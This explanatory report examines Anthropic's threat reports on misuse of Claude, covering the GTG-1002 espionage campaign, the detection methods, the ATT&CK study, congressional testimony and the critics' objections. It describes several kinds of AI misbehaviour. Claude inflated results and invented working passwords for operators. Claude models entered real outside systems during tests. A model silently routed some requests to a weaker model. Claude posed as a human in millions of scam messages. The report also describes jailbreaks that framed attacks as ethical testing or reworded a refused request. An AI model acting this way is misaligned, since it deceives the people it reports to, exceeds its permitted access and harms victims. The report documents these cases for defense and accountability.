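# Anthropic's case for publishing misuse of Claude and for using AI in cyber defense

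## What Anthropic publishes about misuse of Claude

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models. People use Claude in a chat window, in Claude Code (a tool that writes and runs software on the user's instructions) and inside products that other companies build on it. Some use it to break into computer networks, run scams or spread covert propaganda. Since 2025 Anthropic has published threat reports that describe who misused the service, how they did it, and what the company did in response. Anthropic hopes that other developers, defenders and governments will use the findings to protect themselves, and it argues that defenders should use the same abilities that attackers exploit. Critics regard the reports as self-promotion.

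### The four reports

Anthropic dates its reports by month, and the first came out a little later than its title suggests.

- March 2025 (published on 23 April): Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) covered a commercial service running over a hundred political bot accounts, an attempt to exploit leaked security-camera passwords, a recruitment scam, and a novice writing malware.
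- August 2025: Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covered data extortion that may have hit at least 17 organizations, North Koreans holding remote technology jobs under false pretenses, ransomware for sale, and several kinds of fraud.
- November 2025: Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dealt with a single case, the work of a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002.
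- September 2026: Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) collected cases from seven areas of harm.

The early cases often had few known consequences. Of the four in the first report, Anthropic described real-world activity only for the bot accounts and wrote that it had not confirmed any successful use in the other three. Later cases were more serious. In one from the September 2026 report, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it, took more than a terabyte from a single technology provider.

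That last report is by far the broadest. Anthropic released it on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), and it covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The seven areas are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and illicit distillation, which is Anthropic's term for covertly collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a rival model. The influence section has nine cases. The weapons section has six, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents in the five biological cases, and it did not claim that the scientists involved meant any harm.

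Nearly all of this misuse involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic reported no misuse of Claude Fable or its Mythos-class models. Mythos-class models are those with the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first restricted to selected defenders. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, so other misuse may have gone undetected.

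Anthropic also warned that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. A reader can therefore learn from them what some people managed to do with Claude, but not how often anyone does it. (In the first report the company had made a different claim for its examples, calling them representative of broader patterns in its monitoring.)

### How the Threat Intelligence team works

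Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates the cases behind the reports. The team is part of Safeguards, the organization that works on the company's defenses against misuse. Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence* lists the six steps of the team's procedure: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, and share.

Much of the detection depends on classifiers, programs that look for signs of harm in users' requests and in Claude's answers, before or after the answers are delivered. In its first report, Anthropic described the intelligence program as a safety net for harms that the standard screening misses. To find these harms, the team used Clio, an Anthropic tool for spotting patterns across large numbers of conversations, and hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual exchanges and then summarizes the summaries. Leads also come from outside Anthropic.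 A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, led the team to an account producing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

Investigators then review the activity to understand what the user was doing and how. This often requires connecting separate pieces of evidence. For example, one account described in the September 2026 report was used to produce articles for about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Because the sites shared hosting, investigators could link them all to one operator, and then to a French advertising agency.

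Anthropic makes an attribution, a judgment about who is behind an account, only where the evidence allows, and its confidence varies. It linked a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. In another case, someone used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, and Anthropic concluded with only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. The people behind three Iranian propaganda accounts hid their location from Anthropic but told Claude which institutions they worked for. Anthropic gives each group a GTG number (for "Generative Threat Group") so that readers can follow it from one report to the next, even when Anthropic cannot identify it.

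Anthropic disrupts these operations by banning their accounts, which only cuts off their access to Claude. An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to keep producing invented news, and Anthropic expects the people responsible to try again. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on AI models installed on site, so the ban did not affect it, The Next Web reported.

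In the fifth step, strengthening, Anthropic uses the findings to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards. After the extortion case of August 2025, for example, it began developing a classifier for that kind of activity and another method for catching similar behavior in its routine enforcement.

Besides publishing reports, the team shares what it has learned with governments and other companies' security staff when it considers this relevant, and much of this sharing is private. In its summary of the August 2025 cases, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had given details, including indicators of misuse, to safety teams elsewhere.

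### Indicators of compromise and MITRE ATT&CK

Security teams have settled ways of exchanging this kind of information, and the threat reports use two of them.

An indicator of compromise is a trace of an attack that other people can search for in their own systems, such as the network address an attacker connected from, a web domain the attacker registered, or a file's fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file's exact contents). If a hospital's security staff read that a certain address belonged to an extortion gang, they can search their connection records for it the same afternoon, and a match gives them a reason to investigate. Anthropic published lists of these indicators for some of its September 2026 cases, including network addresses, domains and the identifiers of Telegram groups. For influence operations, the equivalent is a list of fake news sites and social media accounts,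 which platforms can check and remove.

Indicators become outdated when attackers change their tools, and AI can speed this up. The September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operator, GTG-20006, whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the program until it escaped detection. A rebuilt file has a new fingerprint, so defenders who search for the old one will miss it.

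Descriptions of an attacker's methods tend to last longer. MITRE ATT&CK, maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE, is a public catalogue of these methods that security teams widely use. It separates tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage (such as getting in or stealing passwords), from techniques, which are the ways of achieving those aims. Phishing, for example, is a technique for getting in that uses deceptive messages to trick people into handing over access. Because every entry has a standard name, defenders can compare a published case with the techniques their own systems can detect. In August 2025 Anthropic described a case in these terms, in which a Chinese actor had used Claude across nearly all of the catalogue's tactics.

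### One case from detection to publication

Anthropic's November 2025 report describes an espionage campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 from sustained activity by a group of users. Anthropic labeled the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it, but the report does not give the evidence for that conclusion.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic mapped the extent of the operation, using Claude to help analyze the data, and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organizations where it thought appropriate and coordinated with the authorities.

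The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main escalations. Software they had built around Claude Code directed the model through the stages of an intrusion, from surveying a target's systems and looking for flaws to collecting passwords and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs for security testing, and the group's own contribution was connecting them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, a figure critics dispute.

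A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude frequently overstated its findings to the operators. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Claude's claim in the logs to have broken into a system was therefore weak evidence that it had. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had validated the successful intrusions, but it did not explain how.

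The company banned the accounts, expanded its detection, improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping a system to catch autonomous attacks early. On 13 November, about two months after the first detection, it published a 13-page report that describes the campaign in six phases. The report names no victims and lists no indicators of compromise.

### What an AI developer can and cannot see

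A company that runs an AI model has access to its users' requests and the model's answers, which victims, security firms and social media platforms normally lack. At its peak, the GTG-1002 campaign made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second, and Anthropic took this as proof that software was driving Claude with little human involvement. A victim would have seen traffic arriving at its servers but would have had no direct way to tell that an AI model had composed it.

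The developer may also see an operation earlier than anyone else. A social media platform usually finds a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, but Anthropic can detect it while the people behind it are still choosing targets and drafting material. Some of the material they give Claude is candid. In the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, the user's standing instructions included a "doctrine" file that named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work.

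Anthropic sees only the parts of an intrusion that pass through Claude, such as commands and their results. It misses whatever the attackers do by hand or with other software. In the GTG-1002 case, it found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams after the initial break-ins. Anthropic could not have seen what those teams did next unless they also used Claude.

Influence operations raise the same difficulty, since the audience is on other platforms. To judge how far a campaign spread, Anthropic relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies. It then rates the campaign on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. It put a Kenyan campaign of fake grassroots posts in Category One and the Central African radio operation in Category Four. Most of the content it found had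 drawn little or no genuine engagement.

Stolen credentials make it harder to tell who is misusing Claude, even inside the service. Software gets access to Claude with an API key, a code that works like a password and identifies the paying customer. One French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, which mixed the malicious requests with those of the keys' real owners.

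OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. Anthropic's Bangladeshi case probably fits that description. The operator had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts. Claude could not generate images, so another company's model presumably made them. In both its August and November 2025 reports, Anthropic wrote that its cases likely reflect how people misuse all the leading models. That is a plausible guess, but Anthropic based it on the records of one service.

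OpenAI and Google publish comparable reports, which provide a partial check. OpenAI's latest is *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). Google's latest is the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026), which covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other companies' AI tools.

Anthropic's findings sometimes overlap with OpenAI's. In September 2026, Anthropic connected the Central African radio operation to Politology, an organization that grew out of Wagner's influence work. A month later, OpenAI found evidence pointing to the same organization behind a campaign in Latin America, whose operators had created a fake research center and fake leaked documents (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The two companies also share leads. Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign after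 OpenAI tipped it off about repeat offenders on its own platform.

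## Anthropic's reasons for publishing

Anthropic already warns victims and passes leads to other companies, and it could do both without publishing its cases. Its stated reasons for publishing are brief and spread over several documents. Anthropic introduced the August 2025 report as an account of how criminals were "actively attempting to find ways around" its safety measures. Logan Graham heads the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. He explained the November 2025 report to Congress a month after it came out. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he called transparency a fundamental value for Anthropic and said "it should be an industry standard."

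Anthropic explained its reasons most fully in the September 2026 report, where it wrote that "we have a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services." It also hoped that other developers would recognize similar patterns on their own platforms, that governments and civil society would better understand how threats develop, and that collective defenses would improve.

### A duty and a prediction

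The responsibility could exist even if nobody acted on the reports. A water company that finds lead in its pipes owes its customers a warning whether or not they buy filters. But the hope is a prediction about what readers will do, and it could be wrong.

Anthropic doesn't explain where the responsibility comes from, but its texts contain most of a fairly strong argument for it. When someone uses Claude to break into a network, the victims never agreed to deal with Anthropic and usually can't tell that an AI model was involved. Graham told Congress that the threat affects all AI models, so the next attack may come through another company's product. The developer that saw the first attack is then best placed to warn everyone else, and may be the only one that can.

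Forrester, a company that sells research and advice to businesses, defends that last step in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*. It argues that the security industry has evidence of early attempts at autonomous attacks only because model providers published it, since nobody else has that view of the attackers. It thinks security teams that dismiss the providers' reports as hype will miss things they need to know. Forrester also acknowledges the commercial motive: "It is marketing, and we can't forget that." Distrust slows the adoption of AI by large companies, and a report in which the provider notices an attack, stops it and adds safeguards helps to reduce that distrust.

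Even if Anthropic does have this duty to disclose misuse, it isn't clear how much the company must disclose, or to whom. The duty would seem to cover ordinary cases too, yet Anthropic picked the September cases because they were notable and novel. And a private message is enough to warn a victim. So the duty supports some form of disclosure, but the case for public reports on selected cases has to rest mostly on the good those reports do.

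The published reports might also do some harm, because attackers can read them. At the hearing Representative Morgan Luttrell asked whether the people behind the espionage campaign were watching Anthropic fix the problem so that they could attack someone weaker. Graham answered that sophisticated actors were already preparing for the next model, which made fast detection important. His answer is reasonable about detection, but it doesn't settle whether publishing helps attackers.

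### Other developers

A report can protect people from misuse of another company's model only if staff there read it, turn the behavior it describes into something their systems can search for, find matching accounts, and stop them.

There is good reason to expect matches. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that the method it had documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of actor it investigated. Free software such as PentAGI now provides much of the same scaffolding, the code that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. An attacker who loses access to Claude can often connect this software to another model.

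Anthropic also appears to give other developers material they can use. According to Graham, it collected the technical indicators from the GTG-1002 espionage campaign and took steps to share them with partners, including other leading AI labs with which it has threat-sharing agreements. Anthropic also receives leads this way, as it did in the Kenyan case.

But all of this happens in private and would work just as well if Anthropic published nothing. No developer is publicly known to have caught someone because of a published Anthropic report, but a developer that did might see no reason to announce it, so the lack of known cases isn't strong evidence that the reports don't help. Publication probably matters most to companies outside the sharing agreements, such as a small firm that sells a coding tool and has no threat intelligence team.

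Forrester suggests that the reports could also affect developers through their customers, who start to expect the same openness from other providers once one describes how attackers abused its product. This makes secrecy harder to defend. However, Forrester treats OpenAI's series and Anthropic's as two examples of one trend, and it offers no evidence that either company published because the other had. Clearer evidence would be a developer that began reporting misuse after its competitors did and gave that as the reason.

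### Security teams and victims

Anthropic could directly notify the organizations that GTG-1002 attacked. Everyone else has to learn about the attacks from a general description and adjust their defenses, such as by changing what they monitor for or which flaws they fix first.

Anthropic's most systematic attempt to inform them is a June 2026 study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyze, summarized the activity on each, and matched the actions in the summaries to entries in MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 ATT&CK tactics.

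Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks or avoid getting caught. Far fewer used it for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer to others in the same network.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening or disabling defenses | 54.9% |
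| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Security analysts traditionally multiply these parts, but Guru and colleagues added them. Multiplying could have given a score of zero to a user who built working malware but had no known victim, because if any part is zero, the product is zero. With addition, that user is still counted as a concern. The drawback of adding is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

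The share of the accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The help people wanted also shifted somewhat toward work inside a victim's network. The use of Claude to discover accounts there rose 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell 8.6%.

For defenders, the most useful result may be that some familiar signs of a dangerous attacker are no longer reliable. Using a wide range of techniques once suggested a skilled and well-funded group. In *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the study, the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts,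 yet its risk score was 100. It differed from those accounts in having software that ran Claude through a whole attack. A security team that ranked attackers by number of techniques would have underrated it.

Guru and colleagues also call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. This difference is less informative than it looks because the score already counts impact, and an intruder moving through a live network will tend to score high on impact.

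None of these percentages measures how common misuse is. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and that left enough detail to analyze. Someone who asked for a single phishing email and never came back probably wouldn't have left enough. The sample also excludes people who used another company's model. Guru and colleagues don't say how many accounts Anthropic banned in total, so readers can't work out what share these 832 represent.

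The rise from 33% to 56% has the same weakness. Suppose that in each six-month period, 200 people use a model to break into networks and 800 use it only to write malware. In the first period, the company catches half of each group, so intruders make up 100 of the 500 people caught, or 20%. In the second, it gets better at spotting intruders and catches all 200, but still catches 400 malware writers. Intruders now make up a third of those caught, though nothing about the attackers has changed.

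This may have happened at Anthropic, which expanded its detection after the GTG-1002 case, about halfway through the study period. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also point to the growing number of requests for help inside compromised networks, but better detection of intruders could produce that increase too. Their claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing has even weaker support, because their evidence is a change in shares.

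There are two signs that organizations outside Anthropic used the findings. Verizon, the American telecommunications company, included 11 months of the data in its 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual study of how breaches happen. That brought the results to security staff who may not read an AI company's blog. Anthropic was also in talks with MITRE about extending ATT&CK, which has no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack by itself. If MITRE adds one, defenders will have a standard name for the behavior and can check whether their tools detect it.

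Neither of these shows that a security team changed its defenses and stopped an intrusion as a result. Anthropic itself most clearly acted on the study, by expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores.

Knowing about a threat may not be the main difficulty. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, said in his written statement that many organizations had known about their flaws and been too slow to fix them. According to Verizon's 2025 breach report, which he cited, organizations had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and the median fix took 32 days. Attackers can begin mass exploitation of known flaws in a median of five days. If Coates is right, a published warning mainly helps organizations that can already act on it quickly.

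### Governments

Events in Congress are easier to follow because the House Committee on Homeland Security published its letters and a transcript. On 26 November 2025, thirteen days after Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002, three Republican chairmen wrote to Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum Xchange to ask for testimony. The committee's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), leaves little doubt that Anthropic's disclosure prompted the hearing, which took place on 17 December.

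Graham asked Congress to give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models before release under voluntary agreements. He also asked for stronger channels for AI labs and the government to share threat intelligence, similar to those for critical infrastructure such as power and water. He said the government should identify the infrastructure that most needs protection so that companies could help defend it with AI.

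He also asked for continued limits on exports of advanced chips to China. He argued that the attackers had used an American model because the limits had held back Chinese ones, and that this was why Anthropic could see and stop them. If China had equally good models of its own, he warned, "we simply won't see the attacks coming."

Graham pointed to a disclosure framework that Anthropic published in July 2025. Under it, the largest developers would disclose how they assess and reduce national security risks, along with their testing procedures and results. His description doesn't mention reports of actual misuse, so publishing them, which he said should be an industry standard, would apparently remain voluntary.

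If publishing the report was meant to give governments a clearer view, it only partly succeeded. Members took the report seriously, but some made stronger claims about the campaign than Graham's testimony supports. Josh Brecheen, one of the chairmen, said that attackers could now run complex campaigns with "little to no human interaction." Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, called the campaign the first known AI-powered cyberattack against the United States. Graham's written testimony described the targets as foreign governments and global companies and stressed that people still had to make decisions at several points.

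Several members also used the report to support positions they already held. Democrats cited it to attack President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, and Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, connected the report to staff losses at the federal cybersecurity agency.

The questioning did bring out more information. Magaziner pressed Graham on why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham replied that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, split the attack into harmless-looking pieces, and told Claude the work was ethical security testing. He also gave, in writing, the grounds for blaming China that the November report had left out: technical evidence from the network the group used to hide itself, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and operators who kept to Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays.

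Graham said less about the government's side. When Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency could see of such incidents, he said he wasn't familiar with the details. He also couldn't tell Brecheen which part of the department Anthropic worked with. Graham runs a research team, so his not knowing may mean little, but the public still has no example of an agency that used Anthropic's information to protect someone.

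The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 bears on his request for better sharing. It protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the government or with each other. The law expired in the fall of 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short extensions and lapses. At the time of the hearing, it was next due to expire on 30 January 2026. Shri Thanedar asked all the witnesses how important a long-term renewal was. Coates and Google's Royal Hansen spoke in favor of one, and Graham didn't answer.

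A year later, the law still has no long-term renewal. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a temporary spending measure would move the deadline to 11 December 2026. At the start of November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension into the annual defense bill. The House version but not the Senate version included one, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

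The main obstacle is a demand unrelated to AI from Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible. He wants any long renewal to include a ban on government pressure over speech on social media, as he explained in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The dispute began before Anthropic published its report and has continued since. The business groups did argue that AI had made renewal more urgent, because models can now find and exploit flaws at machine speed. Anthropic makes a similar argument, but Starks doesn't link the groups' letter to Anthropic's reports.

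The uncertainty may not have done much damage. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought some organizations might have put off starting. He wants Congress to renew the law as it stands for a few years and use the time to update it for AI. He said the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but the law should deal explicitly with newer problems such as distillation attacks.

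## The critics' case that the reports are self-promotion

Most of the public criticism of Anthropic's threat reports dates from the days after 13 November 2025, when the company published its account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Security researchers complained that they could not use or check the report. Other critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Claude's part in the attacks, was advertising its product, or wanted laws that would hurt its competitors. These charges need separate answers because whether a report is honest, whether it helps security teams, and whether it was written to impress customers are different questions.

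### Missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote the day after publication that the report had no indicators of compromise and described ordinary tools that defenders could already detect. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The Stack, a technology news site, collected similar reactions. A consultant who goes by Kostas T called the report "90% Flex 10% Value." An offensive security specialist known as djnn noted that such a report normally includes indicators and a mapping of the attackers' methods to MITRE ATT&CK, neither of which Anthropic had published.

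Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that an organization attacked by GTG-1002 couldn't learn of the attack from the report if Anthropic hadn't contacted it.

The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier on another group with suspected links to China. Volexity included indicators, but it had only circumstantial evidence that the group used a language model, such as nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaigns. Anthropic had direct records of the AI use. It also had indicators, which it shared privately with its partners. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, told CyberScoop.

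Klein's reply answers the charge for those partners and for the victims Anthropic contacted. It doesn't answer it for other companies, and CyberScoop doesn't report a reason for leaving them out. Publishing an attacker's addresses does show the attacker which ones to abandon, but Volexity faced the same problem and published anyway.

Beaumont's two complaints also conflict slightly. If the attackers used common tools that defenders could already detect, fingerprints of those tools would have added little, though the addresses and domains the group used would have been more valuable.

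In September 2026 Anthropic published indicators for most of its main cyber cases and for a large network of deceptive dating apps.

| Case | What readers can search for |
|---|---|
| Russian espionage (GTG-20006) | Names of malware and a list of indicators |
| ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) | Network addresses, Telegram groups, places where stolen data went |
| Fake Claude reseller (GTG-50021) | A list of indicators |
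| Attacks on AI vendors (GTG-50020) | Network addresses |
| Attacks on European political parties (GTG-50029) | Network addresses and domains |
| Dating apps (GTG-15001) | Domains, a network address, app identifiers |
| Chinese espionage and exploit research (GTG-10007) | Nothing |
| Distillation campaigns | No addresses or accounts, only descriptions of methods |

Anthropic gives no addresses from which the GTG-10007 group worked. The omission is awkward because, of all the new cyber cases, this one most resembles GTG-1002. The group's Chinese-speaking operators targeted about fifty organizations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic doesn't name the product either, which is sensible if the flaws are still open.

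Most of the influence cases come with lists of websites, channels or accounts, but some of the surveillance lists are less practical. For an operation that compiled files on religious leaders, the "indicators" are things like the categories of people it targeted and the vocabulary of its templates, which nobody can search for in a connection log.

The September report seems to have drawn less criticism. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarized the cases without quoting a skeptic. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research organization Fraunhofer, lists Anthropic's report and 37 of its GTG labels, so other researchers can refer to the same groups. Malpedia also lists the November 2025 report, so a listing isn't an endorsement.

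Overlap with other investigators' work is better evidence. In July 2026, Microsoft described how attackers stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic later reported the same method in its Russian espionage case. Researchers can compare the two accounts, but they couldn't make such a comparison when Anthropic first described GTG-1002.

### The 80 to 90 percent figure

In the full November 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that its analysis of the campaign's tempo, request volumes and activity patterns "confirms" that the AI did about 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It didn't define a unit of work or explain how it had counted. In the accompanying blog post, Anthropic applied the same figure to "the campaign," which is a broader claim because a campaign also includes choosing the targets and building the software.

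The full report does give two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. Measured by time, Claude did between 86 and 99 percent of the work in both examples.

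But this leaves out the preparation. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the software around Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. Suppose the group attacked 30 targets, each of which took four hours of Claude's time and ten minutes of an operator's. Claude would have done 120 of the 125 hours of work, or 96 percent. If people had also spent 200 hours building the software, Claude's share would drop to 37 percent.

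The first number matters more to a defender who wants to know how quickly such attacks can multiply, because the group wouldn't have to build the software again for its next 30 targets. Klein made roughly this point when he estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. The second number is more relevant to whether unskilled people could have run the campaign, and on that question the critics have a good case. Klein himself called the campaign "not fully automatic or fully agentic," which is much milder than the blog post's description of an attack "executed without substantial human intervention."

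Anthropic also had to correct one of the numbers behind its claim. The blog post first said the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The error had already spread, and in SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, repeated the original number and wondered how the attackers had paid for so much use.

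The corrected rate still suggests that software was sending the requests. It doesn't show how much Claude decided for itself, since an ordinary script can send several requests per second too.

Several experts doubted the figure of 80 to 90 percent autonomy because of Claude's mistakes. Bell thought it was in tension with the report's admission that Claude had exaggerated and invented results. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, made a similar argument in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She thought the case looked more like advanced automation directed by humans, and that existing scripts could have been similarly efficient.

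Claude can work alone for four hours and still return passwords that don't work, so the mistakes don't directly refute the figure. They do reduce the value of that work and increase the human checking it requires. Anthropic acknowledged that the attackers had to validate every result carefully. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited the company with disclosing the attacks but noted that nobody outside the company knew how often people had stepped in or which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well.

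Others thought the disputed percentage was not the main point. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial but that having an AI coordinate them was new. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the autonomy was probably overstated but still found the case worrying, because cheap tools now make espionage easier. Uren (2025), writing for Lawfare, saw a real gain in speed and scale for attackers who don't mind being noticed.

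The September 2026 cases make the November claim more believable. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. GTG-10007 ran thirteen agents that gathered material on a schedule with no human involved. In several other operations, agents attacked multiple victims in parallel for hours or days.

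This time Anthropic sorted the operations by degree of autonomy and didn't give each an overall percentage. It also cautioned, in line with the critics' argument, that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and that some of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. These cases aren't an independent check on the 2025 figure, though, since they also come from Anthropic's records.

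### Frightening reports as advertising

Jones (2025) argued in the Semafor article *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* that apocalyptic claims help sell AI. In the GTG-1002 case, the hackers had picked Claude over Chinese models such as DeepSeek, which implied that Claude was better. The report also cast Anthropic as the responsible company in a risky industry. Jones pointed out that earlier disclosures, including one about Claude attempting blackmail in an experiment, hadn't hurt Anthropic's reputation and had made the company look unusually open.

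The November report gives this reading some support. It ends by advising security teams to try AI for defense, which could make them Anthropic customers, and it mentions that Anthropic's investigators had used Claude extensively to analyze the attack.

Anthropic had also oversold Claude's security skills before. According to The Stack, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, claimed in 2024 that the Opus model could find complex flaws in source code with trivial prompting. Researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Anthropic's later models can find such flaws, but critics in 2025 had some reason to be suspicious.

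As a counterargument, Jones cited consumer research suggesting that scandals damage a company's image and make people less likely to buy from it. Voluntarily disclosing bad news can make a company look honest, but repeated or vague disclosures can provoke skepticism. The November report drew complaints for being vague.

Anthropic also publishes things that make it look bad, which is some evidence against the charge. In 2026 it released accounts of Claude models entering real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, behavior it judged misaligned. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

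Anthropic also admitted a gap in its protections against biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low" and said other gaps of this kind were now more likely. It found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations it reviewed.

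Another disclosure immediately caused trouble for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the system card for Claude Fable 5, a long document about the model's safety, revealed that the model would silently redirect some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker one. Researchers protested, and Anthropic partly gave way.

Critics can still call some of this good publicity. A model that accidentally breaks into a real company's systems is clearly capable, and a developer that discloses the accident looks trustworthy. Anthropic may also have had little choice, because the owners of those systems could have disclosed it themselves. But if both flattering and unflattering disclosures count as marketing, critics could make the same charge whatever Anthropic published.

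The marketing theory is weakest at explaining disclosures that make Claude look neither powerful nor safe, and the September report has several. Claude refused to write a report for suppressing unrest in China, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control." On the dating apps, it posed as a human partner in about 2.36 million messages over two weeks. It stayed in character even in some conversations where people disclosed serious illness and where its own reasoning had identified the harm. Such details seem unlikely to attract customers, except by making the rest of the report more credible.

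### Regulatory capture and the distillation disclosures

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the most political charge. When Senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm to the November report, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture," meaning companies that try to shape rules to serve their own interests. He accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models, which anyone can download and run, "regulated out of existence." LeCun also had an interest, since Meta released such models.

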